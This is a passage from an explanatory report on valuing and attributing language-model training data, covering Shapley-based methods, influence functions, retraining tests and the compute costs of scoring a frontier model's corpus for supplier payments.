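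value of z at update t ≈ η × ∇ℓ(validation) · ∇ℓ(z)

A document earns credit when its gradient points in the same direction as the validation text's gradient, and loses credit when the two point in opposite directions. A more accurate, second-order version subtracts a term for interactions within the batch:

(η²/2) × ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ × H × (sum of all gradients in the batch)

H is the Hessian of the validation loss. Wang and colleagues explain that if the data contains many copies of a document, this term spreads the value among them.

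The one-parameter model with loss ½(θ − x)² shows how much difference the interaction term makes. In this example, θ = 0 and η = 0.1, the batch contains the numbers 2 and 4, and the validation text is 3. The first-order values are 0.6 for the 2 and 1.2 for the 4. The interaction term reduces them to 0.54 and 1.08, which sum to the fall in loss, 1.62. If the owner of the 4 adds a second copy to the batch, each copy is worth 1.00, so the owner's credit rises from 1.08 to 2.00. The correction is slight because a second copy still moves the model in a useful direction in one small step. In a real run, copies would usually land in different batches, where the interaction term doesn't apply.

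The method calculates dot products between documents' gradients without building each gradient separately. In each layer, Wang and colleagues multiply two documents' incoming signals together, do the same with their error signals, and combine the results. Ordinary training already computes both kinds of signal. On one A100 processor, GPT-2 trained on 76.2 sequences per second without attribution, 70.5 with first-order values, 34.4 with second-order values, and 4.2 when every gradient was built separately.

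To check the approximation, they stopped GPT-2 at update 3,500 and estimated the correct values from 1,000 random orders. The first-order values had a root-mean-square error of about 0.0003. Their rank correlation with the estimates was 0.99 at twice the step size and 0.79 at a step size far above normal practice. Wang and colleagues' 2024 version reported errors in the utility itself, generally below 10 per cent for the first-order approximation and below 4 per cent for the second-order.

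These tests show that the shortcut closely matches the method's own definition of value. That definition may not suit a supplier, though, because it credits only the immediate effect of each update. When the one-parameter model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 9, then 2, then 4, the validation loss on 3 falls by 4.30 in total. The first step accounts for 3.38 of that, so the 9 gets most of the credit. Yet without the 9, the other two numbers would have brought the model to a slightly lower loss.

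### What the GPT-2 study found

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the small version of GPT-2, trained on a random subset of the Pile containing about 10 billion tokens. They tested the model on the Pile's validation set. About 16 per cent of the training sequences had negative second-order values. When the team removed these sequences, the model reached a given test loss in about 25 per cent fewer updates. Some of the removed sequences were blank text from PubMed Central or long runs of meaningless digits. Others looked normal, and the team suspects that these merely differed from the validation text.

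The 16 per cent is a share of only about 320,000 sequences, since the scoring run lasted 20,000 updates with 16 sequences in each. A small model scored them early in its training. Influence functions also identified text worth removing, with slightly worse results, but the team computed them only on GPT-2's last linear layers, according to the 2024 version.

Values also depended on when the data was used in training. When the validation text was about mathematics, general web pages had positive values in the first few updates, then negative ones, and finally values near zero. Papers from arXiv received a share of the credit far larger than their share of the corpus. Average values for all sources shrank towards zero as training went on, because later updates improve the model less. Two suppliers with equally good archives could therefore get different amounts of credit if the developer used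 one archive first. The symmetry axiom doesn't prevent this, since the utility function includes the actual order of the batches.

In another test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write texts that were progressively less similar to passages in the training data. When a text shared only a broad topic with its source, such as a story about a violinist who discovers jazz, the source ranked about 142nd out of 320,000 on average. They conclude that some owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks give only weak support for this, because most values were close to zero and even a highly ranked source can have a very small share.

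### Adapting the method to Adam

The formulas above assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Most developers use Adam or a variant. Wang and colleagues did too when they trained GPT-2, but they computed the values as if they had used SGD. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients and of their squares, and takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients are usually large.

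In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the document's gradient in the dot product with the step Adam would take for that document. They treat Adam's stored averages as fixed during each update, which makes documents' contributions additive again. Adam's division by a square root would still rule out the fast calculation, so they approximate the division with a straight line around its value at the previous update.

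The new values had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured effect of single Adam updates, compared with 0.84 for values that assumed SGD. The paper's abstract gives a much lower correlation for the SGD values, 0.11. Training GPT-2 with attribution ran at 95 per cent of normal speed and needed almost no extra memory.

Ding and colleagues also estimated retraining-based values under SGD and under Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. They infer that the value of data depends on the optimiser. Some of the difference could be noise, since retraining-based estimates can vary even with the same optimiser.

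The practical tests used small models. In a sentiment task with 5,000 training sentences, accuracy was 86.8 per cent after removing the lowest-valued 30 per cent and 86.0 per cent after random removal. The difference is about seven sentences in a validation set of 872. More worryingly, when Ding and colleagues repeated the paraphrase test with an 82-million-parameter model, the SGD version ranked the source of a plain paraphrase 150th on average out of about 1,000 texts, while the Adam version ranked it about seventh. Wang and colleagues had found the source in first place out of 320,000. The two studies differ in model, data and training, but a supplier could not safely assume that the earlier result holds elsewhere.

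### Valuing preference data

In post-training, the participants can be a handful of datasets, which makes the full formula more practical. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, valued nine sources of preference data from the public UltraFeedback collection. They needed nine training runs instead of the 511 that ordinary retraining would have taken.

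Their method applies to direct alignment algorithms, which adjust a model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The developer trains on one source after another, and each stage measures changes against the model that the previous stage produced. Tamine and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, a source then shifts the relative log-probability of any two answers by the same amount whatever came before it. The shifts therefore add up. If one source favours a cautious answer over a blunt one by 0.5 and another favours the blunt one by 0.2, training on both favours the cautious one by 0.3. In general, with π₀ for the original model and πᵢ for the model trained on source i alone, the score of an answer y for a group S is

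log π₀(y) + Σ [ log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y) ], summed over the sources i in S

Real training is imperfect, so the researchers compared these scores with models trained on groups of three, six and nine sources. The average discrepancy was at most twice the difference between repeated runs of the same training in all four model families they tried. That is close enough to identify large differences between sources, but perhaps not to divide money between two similar ones.

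The result also depends on training on the sources one after another. Two identical sources would then shift the scores twice as far as one. If a developer pooled them into a single dataset instead, perfect optimisation would produce the same model as training on one copy. Many developers pool their data, so the values may not describe the models they build.

Tamine and colleagues defined utility by using each group's scores to choose among fixed candidate answers, then having three reward models (models that grade answers) assess the choices. On Qwen2.5, the three sets of values broadly agreed, and most of the sources derived from a collection called FLAN had low values. However, the values for ShareGPT and UltraChat differed noticeably from the rest when the grader was UltraRM, which comes from the same project as the UltraFeedback data. Tamine and colleagues accept that the values depend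 on the chosen utility as well as the data.

### Do the axioms make the division fair?

The axioms determine how to divide the credit once someone has specified a utility function and a list of participants. They do not say what to choose. In the example with two news archives and a code collection, several reasonable choices give quite different results:

| What counts | A's share | B's share | C's share |
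|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Square of the test score | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Whether the score reaches 10 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Test score, with the developer as a fourth participant | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Improvement over a model that already has the news | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All five divisions satisfy the four axioms. Squaring the score never changes which of two models is better, but it raises the share of whoever completes the set, and it might be the right choice if revenue grows faster than test scores. The third row would suit a product that nobody buys until the model is good enough. In the fourth row, the developer counts as a participant, because the data is worth nothing without its computers and engineers, and receives the remaining 60 per cent. The last row applies if the developer has already collected the same news from other websites and treats it as a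 free starting point. Fan and colleagues found copied *New York Times* text throughout a web corpus, which suggests that this would often be the case.

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, measured how much an analyst's choices change payouts, using simple prediction tasks on real datasets, mostly medical and social ones. The Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, so it depends partly on models trained on only a few examples, which no developer would build. An analyst might score these models as they are or treat them as untrained. On a credit dataset, varying the size below which models counted as untrained, up to a tenth of the data, changed the median data point's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to fifteen times the average. Switching between two standard measures of error, one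 the square root of the other, also changed many payouts.

Diehl and Wilson also show that a dishonest analyst can, with little extra effort, search a set of defensible utility functions for the one that most favours a chosen group. Their experiments did not include language models, so the size of these effects for a large text corpus is unknown. A developer that chooses the test after seeing the results would still have the same opportunity, and a financial reason to use it.

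Every method of valuation needs a measure of performance, which is one defence of data Shapley, but some methods leave fewer choices open. Diehl and Wilson note that leave-one-out effects involve no small groups, and that squaring a score or taking its root cannot change their ranking of suppliers. However, leave-one-out gives near-duplicates nothing. A better defence of data Shapley is that it limits disputes to the utility function and the participants, which suppliers and a developer could fix in a contract before training begins. In-Run Data Shapley makes this almost unavoidable because it needs the validation text in advance.

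People can object to the symmetry axiom even if they agree on the utility function. If B is a website that copied newspaper A's articles without permission, the two archives contribute equally to every group, so the rule pays B as much as A.

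## Do attribution scores match what happens when models are retrained?

An attribution score predicts how a model would differ if it had been trained without certain data. Researchers can test this prediction by removing the data, retraining the model and comparing the results. They seldom test single documents this way, because removing one usually changes a model less than random variation between training runs does. Instead, they remove groups of documents, or plant material in the training data so that they know in advance what a good method should find.

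### How the tests work

The simplest test is to remove the highest-scoring data, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets. A control model, retrained after removing the same amount of data at random, shows how much of that decline comes from simply having less data. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used MAGIC to score every token in the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the 10 per cent of tokens that had helped most with biosecurity questions raised the model's evaluation loss by 0.062, while random removal raised it by 0.003. The top of that ranking clearly contained influential material. But the test can't show whether the tenth item is worth twice as much as the hundredth, and payments would depend on that.

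The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the scores as a whole. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 subsets that each keep half the training text. The summed scores of the documents in a subset are used to predict how well its model will do on a query. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results, averaged over queries. If the predictions rank four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the actual results rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

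Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 and 50 queries. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, had an LDS of 0.98. SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints, scored 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. The methods that researchers have managed to run on large models or corpora were the least accurate here. EK-FAC's ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.295, so its predictions accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation between subsets.

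Nobody can retrain a frontier model hundreds of times, so Li and colleagues recommend the tail-patch score as a substitute. To compute it, researchers train the finished model a little further on the top-ranked documents and check whether the answer becomes more likely. In Li and colleagues' small-scale tests, methods with a high LDS nearly always had a high tail-patch score too. But training on a document again at the end is different from never having trained on it, so relying on the substitute means assuming part of what a supplier would want to verify.

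### Planted facts and plain word matching

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. The model could have learned these facts only from documents the researchers had written. They checked how many of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

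TRAK, an older gradient-based method, found about 90 per cent of the documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10 per cent when there were fifty per fact, each worded differently. The share EK-FAC found fell from 70 to 45 per cent. TRAK's share fell close to zero when irrelevant documents imitated the phrasing of the test questions. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, did well throughout, although it doesn't use the model.

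Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss function. If the model gives a token probability p, the usual loss has a gradient equal to (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative, the negative log-odds:

−log [ p / (1 − p) ]

When a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. The words that taught the model a fact can therefore receive very low attribution scores once it has learned the fact well. Switching to log-odds and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of source documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a test on a separate benchmark, removing the data TRAK identified reduced accuracy by 8 per cent with the usual gradient and by 40 per cent after switching to log-odds alone.

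The size of these improvements should worry a supplier, because it shows that a document's rank can depend heavily on the loss function used for attribution. In one example, changing the loss function moved a source document from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th. Few publishers negotiating a contract would think to ask which loss function the developer planned to use.

BM25's advantage depends on shared wording. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of practical uses for attribution, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) changed names in the supporting documents (Microsoft to Google, for instance) to make them harder to find by matching words. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 then placed 31 per cent of the supporting documents in its top fifty, and gradient similarity placed 63 per cent. Comparing the model's internal states, without gradients, did as well as gradient similarity.

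Chang and colleagues found that as models and training sets grow, the passages that influence a model overlap more with the passages that state the relevant fact. Results from small models could therefore understate how often attribution finds the documents people expect.

### Filtering a property out of pretraining

Fine-tuning data is easier to control than pretraining data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. For each property they traced, they trained one model on the full training set and another on the same set without the sentences that had that property.

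The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For the facts, the team also trained models on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Filtering worked well for most of the grammatical patterns. The largest model scored 86 per cent on words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, but 54 per cent when trained without sentences containing them.

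The team kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They then used three influence methods to rank about 5 million training sentences by how much more each supported the correct sentence than an incorrect counterpart. For the best method, the table gives the share of each top ten that had the property.

| Property | Share of top ten | BM25 in comparison |
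|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (not "I'm playing anymore") | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

BM25's perfect result is probably due largely to the test's construction. The two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", which makes the test easy for a word search. The test also helped the influence methods by supplying the incorrect sentence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone did not work well for "himself" and "anymore", and a user's question to a chatbot doesn't come with a matching wrong answer.

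Many of the other sentences in the top tens were loosely relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66 per cent of the top ten named only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19 per cent named both. About 22 per cent were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", most of which also named an entity. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on their normalisation of the gradients, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text.

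Models trained without the supporting sentences also got at least four-fifths as many facts right. The team removed every sentence that named both entities and, for less common entities, every sentence that named either. Accuracy on facts with reasonable support in the corpus fell by 3.7 points from 18.8 per cent for Common Corpus, and by 3.2 points from 20.5 per cent for Wikipedia. Some of the filtered models' correct answers may have been guesses based on typical patterns, and the filter may have missed unusual forms of a name.

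Suppose an encyclopedia licenses its articles and asks for credit whenever the model recites a fact from them. It would often be owed almost nothing by the leave-one-out standard, because the model would have given the same answer without its articles. An influence ranking might give most of the credit to pages that mention Paris or France in passing. That could be correct, since models learn from scattered mentions. The fragments are more clearly an error, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified sources could lead to unfair compensation. Their models are small, and they trained and scored each one with a single random seed, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

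### Choosing the method that suits the claim

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found that the choice of method matters a great deal, so a contract could not simply name any one and apply it consistently. They compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks and scored 1,000 documents in each case.

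The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between methods from different families, it exceeded 65 per cent only when word overlap was paired with embeddings. These figures may overstate how well the methods agree, because the prediction rule could reverse a method's order for any given query and still count as a success.

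The study compares the methods with each other, not with retraining, so it can't show which one is right. But two uncorrelated rankings can't both accurately predict the same effect. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. A newspaper whose phrases turn up in a model's answers would benefit from commissioning a word-overlap analysis, while the developer might prefer a gradient method that spreads the credit over thousands of other pages.

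A party could also seek a more favourable result from a single method by rewording the test questions. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, changed the wording or formatting of test questions without changing their content. They then used LESS, a gradient method, to select the best 5 per cent of a fine-tuning dataset for each version. For Llama 2 7B, an average of 48 per cent of the examples selected for at least one of two versions were selected for both. On one commonsense benchmark, the overlap was only 23 per cent. Gu and colleagues' own method increased the average to 58 per cent, but the selection still depended heavily on how the questions were written.

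### Errors that build up during training

Methods that follow the path of training, such as SOURCE, do not assume that the model has reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors that remain in one family of these methods. To find an example's true effect, they left it out of a single update, replayed the rest of the run and recorded the change in loss.

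Much of the error came from applying formulas that assume SGD to models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the standard formula's rank correlation with the true effects was 0.16 at the highest learning rate tested and 0.33 at the lowest. A version derived for AdamW raised these to 0.28 and 0.67. For GPT-2, the corrected version reached 0.84.

The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of updates left in training after the example was used. Each update adds a small error because the formula replaces a curve with a straight line, and later updates carry that error forward. In small image classifiers, the scores were almost perfect for examples used near the end of training and much worse for those used early. Pretraining runs are far longer than any of these experiments. If the same pattern holds there, a supplier's archive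 used in the first week of training would get a much less reliable score than one used in the last week.

### Noise in retraining

Deng and colleagues' replay avoids the randomness of ordinary retraining, which produces a different model each time even from identical data. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. If the researcher averages R runs per subset, then

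observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With one run per subset, a perfect attribution method would therefore score only 0.48 on the classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. Five runs per subset would raise these scores to 0.77 and 0.96. They also show how to estimate and correct for the noise, which cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of two to five.

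Randomness in retraining doesn't explain every poor result. In Quirke and colleagues' comparison, MAGIC scored 0.98 and EK-FAC scored 0.26 on the same retrained models, so randomness in those models doesn't account for EK-FAC's low score.

The effect of a single document is tiny compared with the random variation between training runs. If a document lowers the loss on a query by 0.0001, and runs on identical data differ with a standard deviation of 0.01, measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would take 80,000 runs with the document and another 80,000 without it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They argue that a method should predict how removing data changes the whole range of models that training might produce. In their small experiments, influence functions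 can do this reasonably well, even when they fail to predict any particular retrained model.

That defence is statistically convincing, but it doesn't address Wang and colleagues' objection that suppliers care about the one model a developer sells. Averages over many training runs can also miss important effects. In one of Mlodozeniec and colleagues' examples, removing a data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A payment based on average influence would barely reflect how much that point made training more reliable.

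More accurate approximations can't resolve this, because the parties first have to agree on which quantity to approximate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that researchers should separate the quantity they want to estimate from the method they use to estimate it.

### Effects that only groups have

Researchers sometimes test groups of training samples because the effect of a single sample is too faint. *RL-IF* (2026), which covers simulated robot control, reports a test with 100 random groups of 4,096 training samples and 32 retraining runs for each group. Like the LDS, this test predicts a group's effect by adding up its members' scores, which works only if the members' effects are roughly additive.

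Attribution scores often don't match what happens when models are retrained. If two archives contain the same news, removing either one alone causes no loss, so adding up even their exact leave-one-out effects would wrongly predict no loss from removing both. Their Shapley values correctly predict the loss from removing both, but wrongly predict that removing just one would cause half that loss.

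Complementary documents cause a different error. If a question requires two pieces of information, and documents 1 and 2 both contain the first while documents 3 and 4 both contain the second, a model trained on only two of the four documents can answer with four of the six possible pairs. It can't answer with 1 and 2 or with 3 and 4. The four documents are equally useful, so any set of individual scores that treats them equally gives every pair the same total and can't predict which pairs will fail. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) discusses this kind of case. In its retraining experiments, predictions made by adding up individual scores had a rank correlation with the results of 0.34 in one setting and 0.03 in another.

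*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) shows that the usual estimate for a group, such as an archive, can also hide whether its members' effects reinforce or oppose one another. Splitting the group into several components and adjusting their weights improved the predictions, so some of the lost information can be recovered. But a publisher would then have a score for each combination of components and would still need a rule for turning those scores into one payment.

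### Why the scores can still be useful

Many people who use attribution don't need exact credit. They want to find better training data or remove harmful examples, and a signal that is right on average may be enough. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, in the large majority of their comparisons, sentences with the property had more influence on average than sentences without it, even where the top ten was poor.

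Retraining experiments show that selecting training data can help, although the gains are often small and simpler tools are competitive. The 5 per cent of a fine-tuning dataset selected by Gu and colleagues' method beat a random 5 per cent by an average of 2.1 points for Llama 2 7B and 1.0 point for Qwen3 4B. For Qwen3, the random 5 per cent also beat the full dataset by 1.1 points, so about half of the improvement over the full dataset came from using less data.

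Jiao and colleagues compared ways to select pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on seven tests was 49.8 with random data, 50.3 with data chosen by gradient similarity, and 50.6 with data chosen by a simple classifier that rates how educational a page is. Using gradient similarity took about eleven times as much computation as using random data, while the classifier added almost none.

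Results were similar for data cleaning. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 training examples that LESS rated most likely to be unsafe, the retrained model behaved more safely. But LESS often failed to distinguish unsafe answers from polite refusals of unsafe requests. Adding such refusals to the data lowered its detection score for an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The score for WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

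A developer can tolerate these errors because it can train on the selected data and see whether the model improves. It loses little if the method misjudges a few hundred documents out of thousands. But one of those documents may be all that a supplier sold, and the supplier can't retrain the model to contest its score.

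## Can whole datasets be valued for a frontier model?

A frontier developer probably has enough compute to calculate an attribution score for every document it trained on. Checking those scores by retraining would take many times more compute, so the developer would have little evidence that the scores were right. Valuing whole sources with small models takes much less compute, but the developer would have to assume that the results also hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

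### What it would cost to score every document

Most laboratories keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a disclosure by Anthropic. In that disclosure, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this count includes post-training, and a reply there adds that Anthropic's largest models may exceed 10²⁶.

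Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Pretraining a hypothetical model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token and trains once on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, well within Kaplan's figure. If a graphics processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the run takes about 21 million processor-hours and costs $42 million. The speed and the price are assumptions, and a different price would change all the dollar figures below in proportion.

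Influence functions need the gradient of every training document. Computing these gradients involves the same work as training, so Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, equate the cost with one epoch, a single pass through the training data. For the hypothetical model, that is another $42 million. Published experiments are much smaller:

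| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Operations for one gradient pass | Fraction of the hypothetical pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | 262,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1/170,000,000 |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1/625,000 |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 1/3,900 |
| Hypothetical frontier model | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 |

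Storage would be manageable too. Chang and colleagues saved 65,536 numbers for each of the 365 million passages in their corpus, which took 87 terabytes. Doing the same for 10 trillion tokens of similar passages would take about 5.4 petabytes. Searching all of it at an assumed 1 terabyte per second would take 90 minutes, and many queries could share one search. The curvature tables for EK-FAC would add at most about 10 terabytes, based on Bao and colleagues' figure of up to 5.25 numbers per model weight for one common architecture.

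These storage estimates could be too high or too low. Li and colleagues developed a compressed format that, on a 7-billion-parameter model, took up a twentieth of the space with only a slight loss of quality. That would reduce 5.4 petabytes to about 270 terabytes, though they leave tests at true pretraining scale to future work. But Chang and colleagues found that 65,536 numbers per passage were nearly enough for their two smaller models but not for the one with 8 billion parameters. If the amount stored per passage had to grow in proportion to the model's size, the hypothetical developer would need 340 petabytes.

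Other methods have very different costs. SOURCE needs gradients at six checkpoints, so it would take six passes and cost $250 million. MAGIC would cost about $42 million for each query. In-Run Data Shapley would be by far the cheapest. Its first-order version slowed the training of GPT-2 by about 8 per cent, which would add $3.4 million if the slowdown were the same here. However, it needs the validation text in advance, so a supplier could not use it to ask about a model that already exists.

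Even if scoring a whole dataset is affordable, the scores may be poor, because a method that works on a small collection can fail on a large one. Chang and colleagues tested how well an older method, TRAK, finds sentences that state a given fact, using a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always came first. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had about 300 other candidates, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. Their own method, TrackStar, did much better on the larger search, scoring 0.365, but the hypothetical corpus would contain more than 20 billion passages.

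### What it would cost to check the scores

Retraining tests need many training runs. Computing the linear datamodeling score with 100 random subsets, each containing half the data, would take as much computation as 50 full runs and cost $2.1 billion. Dividing the corpus into 20 equal sources and retraining once without each source would cost about $790 million. Estimating Shapley values from 100 random orders of the same sources would take the equivalent of 950 full runs and cost $40 billion. These figures exclude repeat runs to average out the randomness in training.

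Retraining takes a lot of compute even in academic experiments. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining. A single training run of the hypothetical model would take more than 3,600 times as many GPU-hours.

Retraining a model once without one supplier's archive would cost about $42 million. The largest known data deals are worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so using this test to set a supplier's payment could use up much of that payment.

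A cheaper test is to take a checkpoint from near the end of the run and train two copies on a further 100 billion tokens, one with the archive and one without. The extra training costs about $420,000 per copy. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) recommend small trials like this before a developer acts on an uncertain attribution. But the test measures what the archive adds to a nearly finished model, and they note that the same data can have a different effect at another stage. An archive that helped the model acquire a skill early in training might appear worthless near the end.

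### Valuing sources with small models

The other way to save money is to use small proxy models and value whole sources instead of individual documents. A developer trains a proxy on all the data, trains it again without one source, and records the change in performance. It does this at several model sizes, fits a curve to the results and extends the curve to the size of the frontier model.

With 20 sources, this takes 21 runs per size. A 10-billion-parameter proxy trained on 200 billion tokens has the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the hypothetical model. All 21 runs would cost about $350,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the frontier run. Running each one five times would still cost less than $2 million.

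Xu, Luo and Li (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, propose a simple formula for the extrapolation:

gain in target model = gain in proxy × (proxy parameters / target parameters)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly the benefit of a source shrinks as models grow, and its default value is 0.28. If removing a source lowers a 1-billion-parameter proxy's test score by 2 points, the formula predicts a loss of 0.35 points for a 500-billion-parameter model. With an exponent of 0.2, the predicted loss would be 0.58 points, and with 0.4 it would be 0.17.

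The formula multiplies every source's gain by the same factor, so the exponent does not affect how suppliers would divide a fixed sum, and the formula can never predict a change in the sources' ranking. Xu and colleagues report that their proxy ranked sources almost perfectly in three domains, including mathematical reasoning and code summarisation. But the proxy was a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on word counts, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

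Fitting a separate curve for each source allows the ranking to change. Suppose a developer measures how much the loss rises when it removes a collection of forum posts or a legal archive:

| Model size | Without the forum posts | Without the legal archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
| 1 billion | 0.0200 | 0.0090 |
| 10 billion | 0.0100 | 0.0081 |
| 500 billion (extrapolated) | 0.0031 | 0.0068 |

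The forum posts are worth more in every model the developer trained, but their benefit halves with each tenfold increase in model size, while the legal archive's falls by only a tenth. If both trends continue, the legal archive will be worth about twice as much to the frontier model. But an error of up to 0.001 in either direction in the legal archive's last measurement could put its predicted value anywhere between 0.0054 and 0.0082. A buyer might accept that uncertainty when choosing between sources, but a seller paid in proportion to the predicted value could gain or lose a fifth of the payment because of noise in a single proxy run.

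### Do the rankings hold in larger models?

Findings from a small model sometimes carry over to larger ones. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and colleagues, who used a model with 160 million parameters to identify the tokens that contributed most to toxic output. Discouraging larger models, with up to a billion parameters, from learning those tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. The larger models trained on the same text as the small one, so we don't know whether the findings would transfer to a new corpus.

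Other results are less encouraging. Matlin and colleagues cite studies of models with between 125 million and 7 billion parameters in which rankings from small proxies and quality classifiers diverged from more direct measures of how useful the text was. They also cite tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters with a limited pool of web text. Filtering out the worse pages helped at first, but in long runs, unfiltered text overtook filtered text once the model had to repeat the filtered pages.

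A test with a small proxy model would easily fail to detect this effect. Suppose a filter keeps the best 1 trillion of 10 trillion tokens. A proxy trained on 20 billion tokens would never repeat a page, while a frontier run on 10 trillion tokens would have to go through the filtered text ten times. The test would correctly show that the discarded pages had no value for training the proxy, but this result wouldn't establish their value for the frontier run.

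The length of a training run can affect how valuable a dataset appears, even when the model stays the same size. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, for example, the gain from medical websites was much less clear in the shorter run, so someone who saw only that run might have offered the medical publishers very little.

Open testbeds such as DataDecide could help settle whether results from small models hold for larger ones. Matlin and colleagues want researchers to use them to compare attribution with simpler ways of selecting data, counting all the computation that attribution uses. For now, the largest models in the evidence they cite are less than a fiftieth the size of the hypothetical model.

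### Where the chain of credit breaks

The arithmetic so far applies to suppliers' documents that go directly into one training run. In practice, developers filter and rewrite the documents first and train the model further afterwards.

Filtering makes it unclear what "removing a source" means. Suppose news archives A and B have the same contents, worth 6 units of performance, and deduplication keeps B's copy. Removing B from the finished corpus lowers performance by 6. If the developer instead removes B from the raw collection and repeats the deduplication, A's copy takes its place and performance stays the same. The second calculation is closer to what would have happened if B's owner had refused to sell. An influence function makes the first calculation, because it works from the documents the model trained on.

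Some contributors' work doesn't appear in the corpus. Many of the filters that select training text are classifiers that learn from examples of good text. The people who wrote or rated those examples may have affected the selection of trillions of tokens, but if the examples aren't in the corpus, every method based on training gradients will give their work a score of zero.

#### Several stages of training

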